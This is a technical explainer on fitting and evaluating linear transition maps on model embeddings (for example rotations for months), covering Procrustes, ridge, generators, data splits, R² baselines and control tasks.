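Embeddings often share a large common vector unrelated to x. Centring removes it by subtracting an average. The simplest choice is one average over all the data used for fitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* instead centres within each sentence, which also removes whatever the sentence contributes regardless of the month. But predicting the embedding of a new sentence then requires that sentence's average, so the researcher first has to run the sentence with all twelve months.

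Centring the embeddings from before and after the shift on separate averages changes the hypothesis from a linear map to an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) centres this way before fitting a rotation from a language model's embeddings of statements in one language to its embeddings of the same statements in English, so its complete map is a rotation plus a fixed vector.

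An embedding often has more coordinates than there are pairs, so researchers usually keep only its leading principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 100. These components capture the largest sources of variation, which may be the wording of the sentence rather than the month. Centring the embeddings within each sentence before computing the components reduces this risk.

A cut-off can also keep only one wave of a cosine and sine pair, and that wave alone has no exact shift matrix. In Storan and colleagues' embeddings of the months, the circle that completes one turn a year had eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the circle that completes two had 0.88 and 0.76. Keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 0.8 would retain both components of the first circle but only one of the second.

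Some researchers also whiten the embedding, which means rescaling its directions to equal variance. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* does so to stop a few dominant directions from inflating R². But whitening magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. It also changes lengths and angles, so it can turn an ellipse into a circle and make a map look like a rotation when it wasn't one in the original embedding.

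### Five estimators

The five estimators below are based on different assumptions about the map. Here n is the number of coordinates, K the number of different shift sizes, and b the number of functions in a parametric curve.

| Estimator | Fitted rule | Assumption | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + v(δ) | A shift adds the same vector everywhere | Kn |
| Free affine map | φ(x + δ) = M(δ)φ(x) + a(δ) | Each shift size has its own matrix and vector | K(n² + n) |
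| Orthogonal map | φ(x + δ) = Q(δ)φ(x) | Shifts preserve lengths and angles | Kn(n − 1)/2 |
| Shared generator | φ(x + δ) = exp(δA)φ(x) | Successive shifts multiply their matrices | n² |
| Parametric curve | φ(x) = C·B(x) | The researcher has chosen the right functions B | nb |

With 100 coordinates, three shift sizes and nine functions, the counts are 300, 30,300, 14,850, 10,000 and 900.

The months, numbered from x = 0 for January, provide a test case. Suppose that after centring and reduction each embedding lies at (cos 30°x, sin 30°x), plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The correct map for a step of one month is then a rotation by 30 degrees. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are the values each estimator approaches as the number of sentences grows.

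#### Constant offset

The least-squares estimate of v(δ) is the average of the embedding after the shift minus the embedding before it. Over a full year, every month appears once as a start and once as an end, so the one-month differences sum to zero and the fitted offset is zero. The model then predicts that the embedding never moves. If the researcher fits only the six steps from January to July, the offset has a length of about 1/3 and points from January towards July. The average step from July back to January points in the opposite direction.

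A constant offset works better when the embedding is close to a flat copy of the variable. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a model that predicts how a scene changes after an agent's actions. A linear readout recovered the agent's summed action over a series of moves with a held-out R² of 0.929 from the embeddings before and after the moves, and 0.898 from the difference between them alone. The difference thus contains nearly all the linearly readable information about the shift. A constant offset would produce this result, but it also requires the difference to contain nothing else, such as the agent's starting position.

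#### Free affine map

Put the centred embeddings before the shift in the columns of a matrix X and those after it in the columns of Y. Least squares gives

M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

This is the matrix version of a regression slope, which is the covariance of target and source divided by the variance of the source. The fixed vector a(δ) then follows from the averages of the target and the source.

The inverse exists only if the starting embeddings span all n dimensions, which requires at least n pairs. *Physics-informed dynamic mode decomposition (piDMD)* (Baddoo, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard alternative for physical data such as fluid flows, which is to use the pseudoinverse of X. This gives the smallest of the matrices that fit equally well. That matrix maps any direction missing from X to zero. Every prediction it makes is a weighted sum of the targets in Y, and the paper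 gives this last property as one reason such models rarely generalise beyond their training data.

For the months, the free map correctly rotates by 30 degrees, but it multiplies lengths by 0.98 instead of 1 because noise in the starting embeddings shrinks the estimate.

#### Orthogonal map

An orthogonal matrix can rotate and reflect but not stretch. Finding the one that best carries X to Y is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains only stretching factors. Leaving out the stretching gives

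Q = UVᵀ.

The solution is unique only if YXᵀ has full rank. With too few pairs, Q is partly arbitrary in directions the data do not cover. The formula can also return a reflection, which the researcher has to exclude if only rotations make sense. For the months, the formula gives a rotation by 30 degrees with no shrinkage.

The constraint is wrong for a spiral or a parabola, where a shift changes lengths. When it is right, it makes the fit much more stable. Baddoo and colleagues fitted a travelling wave with 2% noise and found that the unconstrained map's forecasts diverged, while a matrix constrained to treat every position alike gave accurate forecasts. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), a review of these methods, explains that such constraints also reduce the data needed.

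A lower squared error does not always mean a better map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared maps between the embeddings of separate language models, each trained on one language. The free affine map had a mean squared error of 0.439, against 0.689 for the orthogonal map. But the orthogonal map identified the matching sentence more accurately, scoring 88.7% on the standard test. The paper attributes this to the free map's ability to reduce the error by distorting angles.

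A good estimate of the angle can also be misleading. In *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020) fitted a matrix for each of four movements of a disc that re-enters an image at the opposite edge. The true rotation was about 53 degrees per step. For a standard variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, the average error in the angle was 3 degrees, but its standard deviation over three runs was 21 degrees. The matrices also predicted the next embedding much less accurately than in a model trained on labelled movements.

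#### Shared generator

The first three estimators treat each shift size separately, so nothing forces the matrix for two months to be the square of the matrix for one. A shared generator builds this in. The researcher chooses A to minimise

Σ ‖φ(x + δ) − exp(δA)φ(x)‖²

over pairs of all shift sizes. Because A appears in an exponent, there is no simple formula for the minimum, and researchers search for it numerically.

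Keurti and colleagues also use matrix exponentials, but they train the embedding at the same time as the matrices. They show that training only on one-step predictions can then end in a trivial solution where every action leaves the embedding unchanged, so their method predicts two steps and also reconstructs the images. A test of a finished network avoids this problem because the embedding is fixed.

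Fitting a single generator to pairs of months one, two and three months apart gives a rotation of 30 degrees and a shrinkage in length of about 0.8% per month. Maps fitted separately to each shift would shrink lengths by about 2% at all three shifts. A single generator cannot match this because its shrinkage compounds with each month, so the fit gives a smaller monthly rate.

#### Parametric curve

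A researcher who expects a particular curve can fit it directly. Let B(x) be a list of chosen functions of x, such as cos 30°x and sin 30°x. If the columns of Φ are the embeddings and the columns of B are the values of the functions for the same inputs, then

C = ΦBᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹.

A shift matrix follows if the functions are closed under shifts, meaning that some matrix T(δ) satisfies B(x + δ) = T(δ)B(x). Every cosine then needs its sine, and x needs a constant. If the columns of C are linearly independent,

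M(δ) = C T(δ) C⁺, where C⁺ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ.

In the months example, C approaches the identity matrix, and M(δ) is a rotation by 30 degrees per month. Noise does not shrink it, because the regression's inputs are known values of x rather than noisy embeddings.

The main risk is choosing the functions badly, or choosing them to suit the data. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the embeddings of numbers with a straight line plus a sine and cosine for each of four periods. They chose three of the periods from peaks in the embeddings' frequency spectrum, and the fourth, 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. A good fit with periods chosen this way needs confirmation on other data.

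### Penalising large matrices

With many coordinates and few pairs, a free map can fit noise. Ridge regression reduces this by adding a penalty λ‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The solution becomes

M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Ridge multiplies the least-squares map by s/(s + λ) along each principal direction of the starting embeddings, where s is their sum of squares in that direction. This shrinks the map most along directions with little variance, which is useful because noise affects the map most there.

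As λ grows, the matrix approaches zero. On centred data, the zero matrix predicts the average embedding for every input, so it would move every month to the centre of the circle. With λ equal to 0.05 times the number of pairs, the map still rotates each month by 30 degrees but multiplies its distance from the centre by 0.89. Twelve applications should return January to its starting point, but they leave it at about a quarter of its original distance.

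For a small shift, "nothing changes" is a more sensible default than "everything moves to the average". The penalty λ‖M − I‖² shrinks the map towards the identity instead, and gives

M = (YXᵀ + λI)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The result is the same as applying ordinary ridge to the differences Y − X and adding the identity. With the same λ, the map for the months now turns by 27.4 degrees and multiplies lengths by 0.97. It is half as far from the correct matrix as the ordinary ridge map, but it still underestimates the rotation. Without noise, the two penalties cause equal errors for a rotation of 60 degrees, or two months, and shrinking toward the identity causes the larger error beyond that.

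Painter and colleagues also pull the matrices in their model towards the identity, but they do so to use as few distinct matrices as possible. Sparse regression, which sets most entries of the matrix to zero, is another option for image features.

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model with several values and comparing predictions on data left out of each fit. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) leaves out whole trajectories rather than single steps when it fits one affine map to a world model's predicted changes. The map leaves much of the variation unexplained on all four tasks.

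The score used for the comparison matters too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) chose penalties for maps between different models by the cosine between predicted and actual vectors. Cosine ignores length, so it doesn't count ridge's overall shrinkage as an error. As the penalty grows, M approaches a multiple of YXᵀ, and removing the stretching from that matrix gives the Procrustes solution. In one set of experiments, cross-validation chose a penalty near this limit, and the rotation alone retained 85% of ridge's steering effect. A λ chosen by cosine could be far too large for predicting the embedding itself.

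### Why the generator is ambiguous

A generator determines the matrix for every shift, but several generators can produce the same matrix for a single shift. For example, rotations by 90, −270 and 450 degrees all end in the same position, so generators that rotate by these amounts per step have the same one-step matrix. The same ambiguity makes a wheel on film seem to run backwards when it turns too far between frames.

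Recovering the generator A from the one-step matrix exp(A) requires a matrix logarithm. *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification* (Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves, 2016) describes all the solutions. If exp(A) has an eigenvalue e^(iθ), the corresponding eigenvalue of A can be i(θ + 2πj) for any whole number j. For A to be real, its eigenvalue corresponding to e^(−iθ) must then be −i(θ + 2πj).

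The usual choice is the principal logarithm, whose eigenvalues have imaginary parts between −π and π. Choosing it means assuming the slowest rotation that fits. It returns the true generator if every rotation covers less than half a turn per step, so faster rotations require smaller steps. *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) extends this condition to a class of nonlinear systems.

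A one-month shift rotates the months by only 30 degrees, so the principal logarithm is correct. If the researcher had only pairs three months apart, the fitted rotation of 90 degrees would be consistent with 30, 150 or −90 degrees a month. Adding pairs four months apart, which rotate by 120 degrees, would resolve the ambiguity, because only 30 degrees a month fits both rotations.

Data at whole months cannot rule out extra full turns within each month. This does not matter if x takes only whole-number values, because all the remaining generators give the same predictions there. Between whole numbers, their predictions differ. After half a step, a generator that turns by 90 degrees per step predicts a turn of 45 degrees, while one that turns by −270 degrees per step predicts −135 degrees.

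A feature with period 2, such as the alternating coordinate of the months, is a harder case. Each step is half a turn, which ends at the same point clockwise or anticlockwise, so the data do not determine the direction of rotation. The one-step matrix also has an eigenvalue of −1, so it has no principal logarithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 2 among the waves they fitted to numbers. Their formula contains the sine of period 2, sin πx, which is zero at every whole number, so no fit to whole numbers can determine its column of C.

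When smaller steps are unavailable, Yue and colleagues suggest using other knowledge about A. If A is known to contain many zeros, the researcher can limit the generator's size, which leaves finitely many candidates, and choose the sparsest. This approach suits a gene network, where a zero means that one gene does not directly affect another. But the axes of a reduced embedding come from a principal component analysis, so there is less reason to expect zeros.

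### Undoing the transformation

An older line of research tests for a linear action by reversing the shifts. It began with *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), which calls a representation disentangled if it keeps separate properties of the world in separate parts of the embedding. The definition starts from a group of changes that splits into independent subgroups, such as moving an object horizontally, moving it vertically and changing its colour. The embedding must be equivariant to all of them and must split into subspaces that each respond to only one subgroup. If each change also acts on the embedding as a matrix, the representation is linearly disentangled.

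Their example is an object that slides around a picture, re-entering at the opposite edge, and changes colour around a circle of hues. If each property has its own circle in the embedding, a step in one property rotates only that property's circle. An image model that Higgins and colleagues trained on such a world instead placed each property roughly along a straight line. A step was then roughly a constant offset, and the embedding did not capture that the last position is next to the first.

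The definition does not allow every intuitive separation. For example, rotations in three dimensions have to share one subspace. They do not split into three independent subgroups, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from turning it in the opposite order.

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the definition into a score. Suppose z₁, …, z_N are embeddings of one object after known rotations g₁, …, g_N. If the embedding rotates with the object, rotating each zᵢ back by the known amount brings them all to the same point. The metric is the spread that remains:

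D = minimum over ρ of (1/N) Σ ‖ρ(gᵢ)⁻¹zᵢ − m‖²,

where ρ assigns a matrix to each rotation and m is the average of the rotated-back embeddings. A value of zero is perfect. In the full definition, ρ ranges over all linearly disentangled representations, and the way of measuring distance depends on the representation, the encoder and the data.

The practical version scores one property at a time. For each setting of the other properties, it subtracts the average embedding over all values of that property. It then projects the results onto their first two principal components and rotates each point back by ω times its known angle, trying every integer ω from −10 to 10. The property's score is the smallest spread of the rotated points across these values of ω, and the average score over all properties is an upper bound on D.

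For the noisy months, ω = 1 brings every embedding close to January's and leaves a spread of 0.02, the combined noise variance of the two coordinates. Setting ω = 0 leaves the points where they are, with a spread of 1.02. Rotations are again ambiguous, because with only twelve months ω = 2 and ω = −10 give identical results. Tonnaer and colleagues used 64 or 72 angles, which avoids such duplicates within their range of ω values.

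The score is stricter than a test of whether one matrix works across contexts. If a chair and a lamp trace circles that differ only in size, one rotation matrix works for both. But if the radii are 1 and 2, reversing the rotations leaves the chair's points at distance 1 from the centre and the lamp's at distance 2, a spread of 0.25. This embedding does fail Higgins and colleagues' definition, because positions in the angle subspace also depend on the object. The practical version of the score also looks for a single rotation in one plane, so it would penalise an embedding that follows a parabola, even though a linear action can move points along a parabola.

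Tonnaer and colleagues found that standard methods for learning disentangled representations scored poorly. Methods trained with some known transformations could score well, and their own method scored close to zero, the best possible score, on two of the image sets. Researchers now use the underlying definition of disentanglement mostly to design models. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) adds a penalty when an action changes coordinates it should not affect. *MIRROR* (2026) learns embeddings of a robot's observations and actions on which fixed matrices represent the symmetries.

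## Held-out data, R² and baselines

With 100 coordinates, a free affine map has 10,100 parameters for each shift size. It can fit its training pairs closely even if the embeddings follow no rule, so only a held-out score counts as evidence. The conclusion a good score supports depends on which data the researcher holds out and how well a trivial prediction would have done.

### When an exact fit is guaranteed

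Let X hold N starting embeddings of d coordinates and Y their targets, one per column. If the columns of X are linearly independent, which requires N to be at most d, then XᵀX has an inverse, and the matrix

M = Y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

satisfies MX = Y exactly. This holds for any Y, so even random targets would give a training R² of 1. Linear readouts have the same freedom, so a training R² of 1.0 on 26 numbers means nothing if their embeddings are linearly independent.

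Even with more pairs than coordinates, an affine map fits some of the training data by chance. If the targets are unrelated to the starting embeddings, its average training R² is d/(N − 1). With 100 coordinates, that is 0.67 for 150 pairs and 0.08 for 1,200 pairs. On new data, the map fitted to 150 unrelated pairs would have an R² of about −2, because it can't predict the targets and its predictions add error. This error grows sharply as N falls towards d, which is also where the test error of Karkada and colleagues' year probes peaked.

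### What to hold out

| Held out | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | March to April in one sentence | The map predicts new pairings of familiar values and familiar contexts |
| Contexts | Every pair from 20 of 100 sentences | The same map works in new sentences, for values used in fitting |
| Single values of x | Every pair that includes 37 | The map fills small gaps between known values |
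| A block of x | Every pair that includes a number from 41 to 60 | The map works far from any value used in fitting |

Holding out a block at the end of the variable's range tests extrapolation. A researcher can also hold out large step sizes to test whether small shifts predict large ones.

Holding out contexts tests whether one map works in every context, but not whether the values of x follow a rule. Suppose the twelve months have linearly independent embeddings that are the same in every sentence. Then some matrix maps each month to the next, and it works perfectly in new sentences. But for any other order of the months, such as one that goes from January to September to April, there is also a matrix that works just as well, because each matrix acts as a lookup table. Holding out a value of x removes its entry from the table, so the prediction for that value has to come from the other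 values.

### Pairs that share an embedding

A random split of the pairs can put (5, 6) in the training set and (6, 7) in the test set. Both pairs contain the embedding of 6, so the test pair isn't independent of the training set.

With a shared generator, this overlap can give away the answer. Let the embeddings of 5, 6 and 7 be three unrelated random vectors, and let the training set contain (5, 6), a shift of 1, and (5, 7), a shift of 2. If M is the one-step matrix, an exact fit requires Mφ(5) = φ(6) and M²φ(5) = φ(7). It follows that

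Mφ(6) = M²φ(5) = φ(7),

so the model predicts the test pair (6, 7) perfectly although there was no rule to find.

Holding out one-step pairs rather than whole sentences can leak context from the training set into the test set. Suppose embeddings have 1,000 coordinates and each sentence adds its own random vector to all its embeddings, while x moves them around a circle in a separate plane. The sentence vectors account for 90% of the variance. A free map fitted with the pseudoinverse to pairs from 100 sentences learns to rotate the circle and copy those 100 sentence vectors, so it predicts a test pair from one of the same sentences perfectly. In a new sentence, only about a tenth of the sentence vector's squared length lies in directions that the training sentences cover. The map sends the rest to zero, and R² falls from 1 to about 0.19. A penalty that shrinks the map towards the identity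 would avoid this failure, because the map would then also copy directions missing from the training data.

The remedy is to split the values or the contexts before forming pairs. Wallace, Wang and colleagues did this in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) when they trained a network to add two numbers from their embeddings. They split the integers into a training pool (80%) and a test pool (20%), then formed pairs within each pool.

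Splitting the numbers at random leaves few pairs of neighbouring numbers for testing. The numbers from 1 to 100 form 99 one-step pairs, and if the test pool is a random fifth of the numbers, only about 4 pairs lie entirely inside it. About 32 have one number in each pool, and the researcher has to discard them or score them separately. Holding out the block from 41 to 60 instead gives 19 test pairs and only 2 with one number in each pool.

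Biologists have the same problem when they predict which molecules interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a scheme by Park and Marcotte that scores test pairs separately according to whether both proteins, one or neither appeared in training. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, show that an ordinary split can mislead. For pairs of drugs and proteins, a baseline that ignored the drug and used only the protein's known interactions performed about as well as advanced models. They also object that completely separate test sets discard too much data, and propose balancing the positive and negative examples of each molecule instead.

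The corresponding baseline for a transition model is the average training embedding at x + δ, whatever the starting embedding. If a model can't beat this baseline, its predictions retain nothing specific to the individual sentence or image.

### Preparing data after the split

The researcher should compute the principal components, any whitening and the mean used for centring from the training data alone. Components computed from all the data tilt towards directions in which the test embeddings happen to vary. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) describes a study of gene measurements in which reducing dimension before the split made cross-validated results too optimistic. The researcher also has to choose the penalty λ and the layer without using the test data.

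Even correctly computed components can hide a failure. In the example with 100 sentences, the components span the training sentences' vectors and the plane of the circle. Projecting a new sentence onto them removes nine tenths of its sentence vector from the target, which is the part the map gets wrong. The R² is 1 in the reduced space and 0.19 in the full space. The reduced score measures the fit only within the components, so readers also need to know what share of the test variance the components retain.

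### Harder splits in two older studies

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) shows how much the choice of split can matter. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods to recover properties of images, such as size, colour and position. They selected about 30% of the images for training in four ways. The random split mixed all values, the composition split withheld certain combinations of values that each appeared in training, the interpolation split withheld values at regular intervals, and the extrapolation split withheld the highest values.

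These are the R² scores of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on simple shapes (dSprites), computer-drawn rooms (Shapes3D) and photographs of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D):

| Images | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Shapes3D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| MPI3D | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The failures on MPI3D were not apparent from the random split. When a property took a withheld value, the models tended to predict a value closer to the training average, but they still predicted the other properties fairly accurately. Pretraining ResNet-50 on a large collection of other photographs raised its extrapolation score on MPI3D to 0.54 but left its composition score at 0.24.

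Schott and colleagues trained a new copy of the network for each split, so a low score may come from the embedding, the readout or both. A low score is easier to interpret when the network is already trained, because the withheld values may have been in its training data and are left out only when fitting the rule. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* has since linked success on new combinations of concepts to embeddings that are sums of one part per concept.

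In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear readouts to the Llama-2 models' embeddings of names. For the largest model, the held-out R² for latitude and longitude was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. To prevent some leaks between the training and held-out data, they kept buildings in the same complex, and works by the same creator, on the same side of the split.

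"Language Models Represent Space and Time" points out that a readout could score well even if the embedding contained no map. If the embedding has a separate direction for each country, the readout can give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. It then places every city at the centre of its country, and the geography comes from the regression. To test for this, the paper holds out one whole region or period at a time.

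Their score for this test was the proximity error, the share of other names that the readout places closer to the correct point than the name in question. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. The results for the largest model were:

| Names | Block held out | Error with ordinary split | Error with block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
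| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Holding out countries more than doubled the error, but it stayed far below chance. The readouts placed held-out countries in roughly the right direction relative to others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents space, since the model might also have features for regions that don't follow national borders. The readouts generalized much better to held-out decades, but most of those decades fall between decades in the training data, so for them the test measures interpolation across a gap.

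*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of these scores the spelling of the names could explain, by predicting the same coordinates and dates from counts of short letter sequences, without a language model. Spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. The language model's readouts still closed 63–77% of the gap between those scores and 1. For New York City, spelling reached 0.33, about the same as the largest model's 0.36 and better than the smallest model's 0.22. Some names there contain a borough or a number, so these scores are not evidence that the models have a map of the city. For songs, films and books, spelling reached only 0.16, against 0.79 to 0.89 for the models.

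### Whose mean and which variance

R² compares the prediction error with a variance, but researchers choose that variance differently. Suppose a linear readout fitted on the numbers 1 to 80 gives answers that are always 10 too low on the numbers 81 to 100. Its mean squared error is 100. Its R² depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Value | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Test numbers around their own mean, 90.5 | 33.25 | −2.01 |
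| All 100 numbers around their mean, 50.5 | 833.25 | 0.88 |
| Test numbers around the training mean, 40.5 | 2,533.25 | 0.96 |

The usual formula for R² compares a model's squared error with the error from always predicting the mean of the test targets. Nobody knows that mean before the test, so a score of 0 is harder to reach than it sounds. The training mean is a baseline that a researcher could have used, but it gives a high score to any prediction in roughly the right region. Schott and colleagues instead divided by the variance over the full dataset. A held-out R² is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the denominator, especially when the test set covers a narrow range of the variable.

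R² is negative whenever the squared error exceeds the denominator. Least squares with a constant term can't do worse than the mean on its training data, but it can on new data. In the example, a model that always predicted 40.5 would have an R² of −75, −2.04 or 0, depending on the row of the table. Models whose predictions are pulled towards the training mean can therefore have a negative R² on high values, as several of Schott and colleagues' networks did.

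R² can be pooled or averaged across an embedding's coordinates. Pooled R² is one minus the sum of the coordinates' mean squared errors divided by the sum of their variances. Averaged R² is the mean of the coordinates' individual R² scores. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.99, and nine others each have a variance of 1 and an R² of 0. The pooled R² is 0.91 and the averaged R² is 0.10.

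Pooled R² is the average of the per-coordinate R² values weighted by variance, so it can be high even if the map predicts only a few high-variance coordinates well. Averaged R² weights every coordinate equally, including those that contain only noise, and it can change when the embedding is rotated, while pooled R² stays the same. If x moves the embedding within a known plane, reporting R² for that plane as well shows whether the map predicts the variation due to x.

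### The identity baseline

The simplest transition model predicts that the embedding doesn't change. A circle shows how well this can score for a small shift. Let the embeddings lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that their mean is the centre and their variance, summed over both coordinates, is 1. A shift by an angle δ moves each embedding by a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos δ. This is the squared error of predicting no change, so

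R² of the identity = 1 − (2 − 2 cos δ) = 2 cos δ − 1.

The identity baseline has an R² of 0.97 for a rotation of 10 degrees, 0.73 for 30 degrees, 0 for 60 degrees and −3 for 180 degrees. It can score even higher on a straight line, with an R² of 0.999 when the numbers from 1 to 100 are shifted by 1. A score near 1 for a small shift may therefore show only that the points barely moved.

The skill score replaces the variance in the denominator with the error of the identity baseline:

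skill = 1 − Σ‖φ(x + δ) − ŷ‖² / Σ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = (R² − R²ᵢ) / (1 − R²ᵢ),

where ŷ is the model's prediction and R²ᵢ is the R² of the identity. A skill of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting no change, and 1 means perfect prediction. The mean of the targets has dropped out, so the choice between test mean and training mean no longer matters. The same R² of 0.98 corresponds to very different skills:

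| Shift on the circle | R² of the identity | R² of the best rescaling | Skill of a model with R² = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 60° | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 90° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The third column is for a model that multiplies every embedding by cos δ, which moves each point towards the centre without rotating it. Its R² is cos² δ. At 60 degrees its skill is 0.25, so positive skill alone doesn't show that a model has learned the rotation. For shifts above 60 degrees, predicting the mean beats predicting no change, and a skill score relative to the identity overstates the model's performance. Reporting both baselines covers small and large shifts.

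Differences between contexts raise the identity's R² further. If sentence vectors account for 90% of the variance and the circle for 10%, predicting no change gets the sentence vector right and errs only on the circle. R² at 60 degrees then rises from 0 to 0.90, and even at half a turn it is 0.60. The skill score corrects for this too, because subtracting φ(x) from φ(x + δ) cancels the sentence vector.

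### Shuffled orders and control tasks

Another check measures how well the same method would score if the order of the values carried no information. The researcher draws a random order of the months, uses that order for every sentence, and repeats the whole procedure, including any search over layers and penalties. If none of 999 random orders scores as high as the calendar order, the probability of scoring that high by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

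How strongly a high R² supports the calendar order depends on how many components the researcher keeps. The centred embeddings of twelve months span at most 11 dimensions. If the researcher keeps k components and reassigns the twelve targets at random, the average R² is k/11, by the same formula as before. That is 0.18 with two components, 0.36 with four and 1 with all 11. The true order gives an R² of 1 each time if each component's partner is present and there is no noise. That R² is therefore strong evidence for the calendar order with two components, but no evidence with all 11. Testing on new sentences doesn't change this, because the same twelve vectors recur in them.

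Beating shuffled orders is also a low standard for a variable with many values. Any embedding that follows a smooth curve passes, because neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings. A logarithmic embedding would pass easily, even though addition does not act linearly on it.

Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) introduced a similar check for readouts. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

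A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the embedding. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 points against 31.4.

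A control task gives each word a fixed random label, so it works only if the same words appear in training and test. A probe can't predict the random label of a new word better than chance, and Hewitt and Liang note that this limits the control score. Holding out values of x already prevents memorisation, so a control task is most useful when the split holds out contexts instead.

Two papers criticise how the control works. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially with embeddings from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the embedding reveals a word's identity, as well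 as on the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, often in more specific forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict success from a model's internal states at successive positions in its reasoning. A probe could score well from the position alone, by predicting the usual success rate there. The paper therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any link to the individual question. All 50 probes beat this control.

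The corresponding shuffle for a transition model pairs the March embedding of one sentence with the April embedding of another, which keeps the step from March to April but mismatches the sentences. If the model scores no higher on correctly matched pairs, it is predicting an average April embedding without using the sentence context.

An untrained network is a further baseline, because the input itself may reveal x. Wallace and colleagues trained probes to recover the value of integers from 0 to 999 and tested them on held-out integers from the same range. The typical error was 293 with random vectors, about what guessing the mean would give, and 13.8 with GloVe word embeddings. It was only 9.7 with an untrained network that read the digits one by one using random weights. For such an architecture, recovering a number's value accurately is therefore weak evidence that training created a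 representation of it.

### An upper limit on R²

The baselines show how high a score can be without any rule. It also helps to know the highest score a linear map could reach. *Activation Transport Operators* (Szablewski and Masiak, 2025) derives this maximum for linear maps that predict a language model's embedding at one layer from the same token's embedding at an earlier layer. The same argument applies to embeddings before and after a shift.

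Centre and whiten the starting embeddings and the targets separately, so that each set's covariance matrix is the identity. Call the results u and v, and let C be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of v and those of u. For any matrix B, the expected squared error of predicting v by Bu is

E‖v − Bu‖² = d − ‖C‖² + ‖B − C‖²,

where ‖·‖² applied to a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Only the last term depends on B, and it is zero when B = C, so no linear map can have an error below d − ‖C‖². The total variance of v is d. The highest possible R² is therefore ‖C‖²/d, or

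R² limit = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_d²) / d,

where ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ_d are the singular values of C, known as canonical correlations. The largest is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the starting coordinates and any weighted sum of the target coordinates. If the map may use only r independent directions, the best choice keeps the r largest correlations, and the sum stops at ρᵣ².

In the noisy circle of months used to compare the estimators, each coordinate has a variance of 0.5 from the circle and 0.01 from noise. Both canonical correlations are therefore 0.5/0.51, or 0.98, and the limit on R² is 0.961. The true rotation also has an R² of 0.961, to three decimals, so its shortfall of 0.039 from 1 is not evidence against a linear action.

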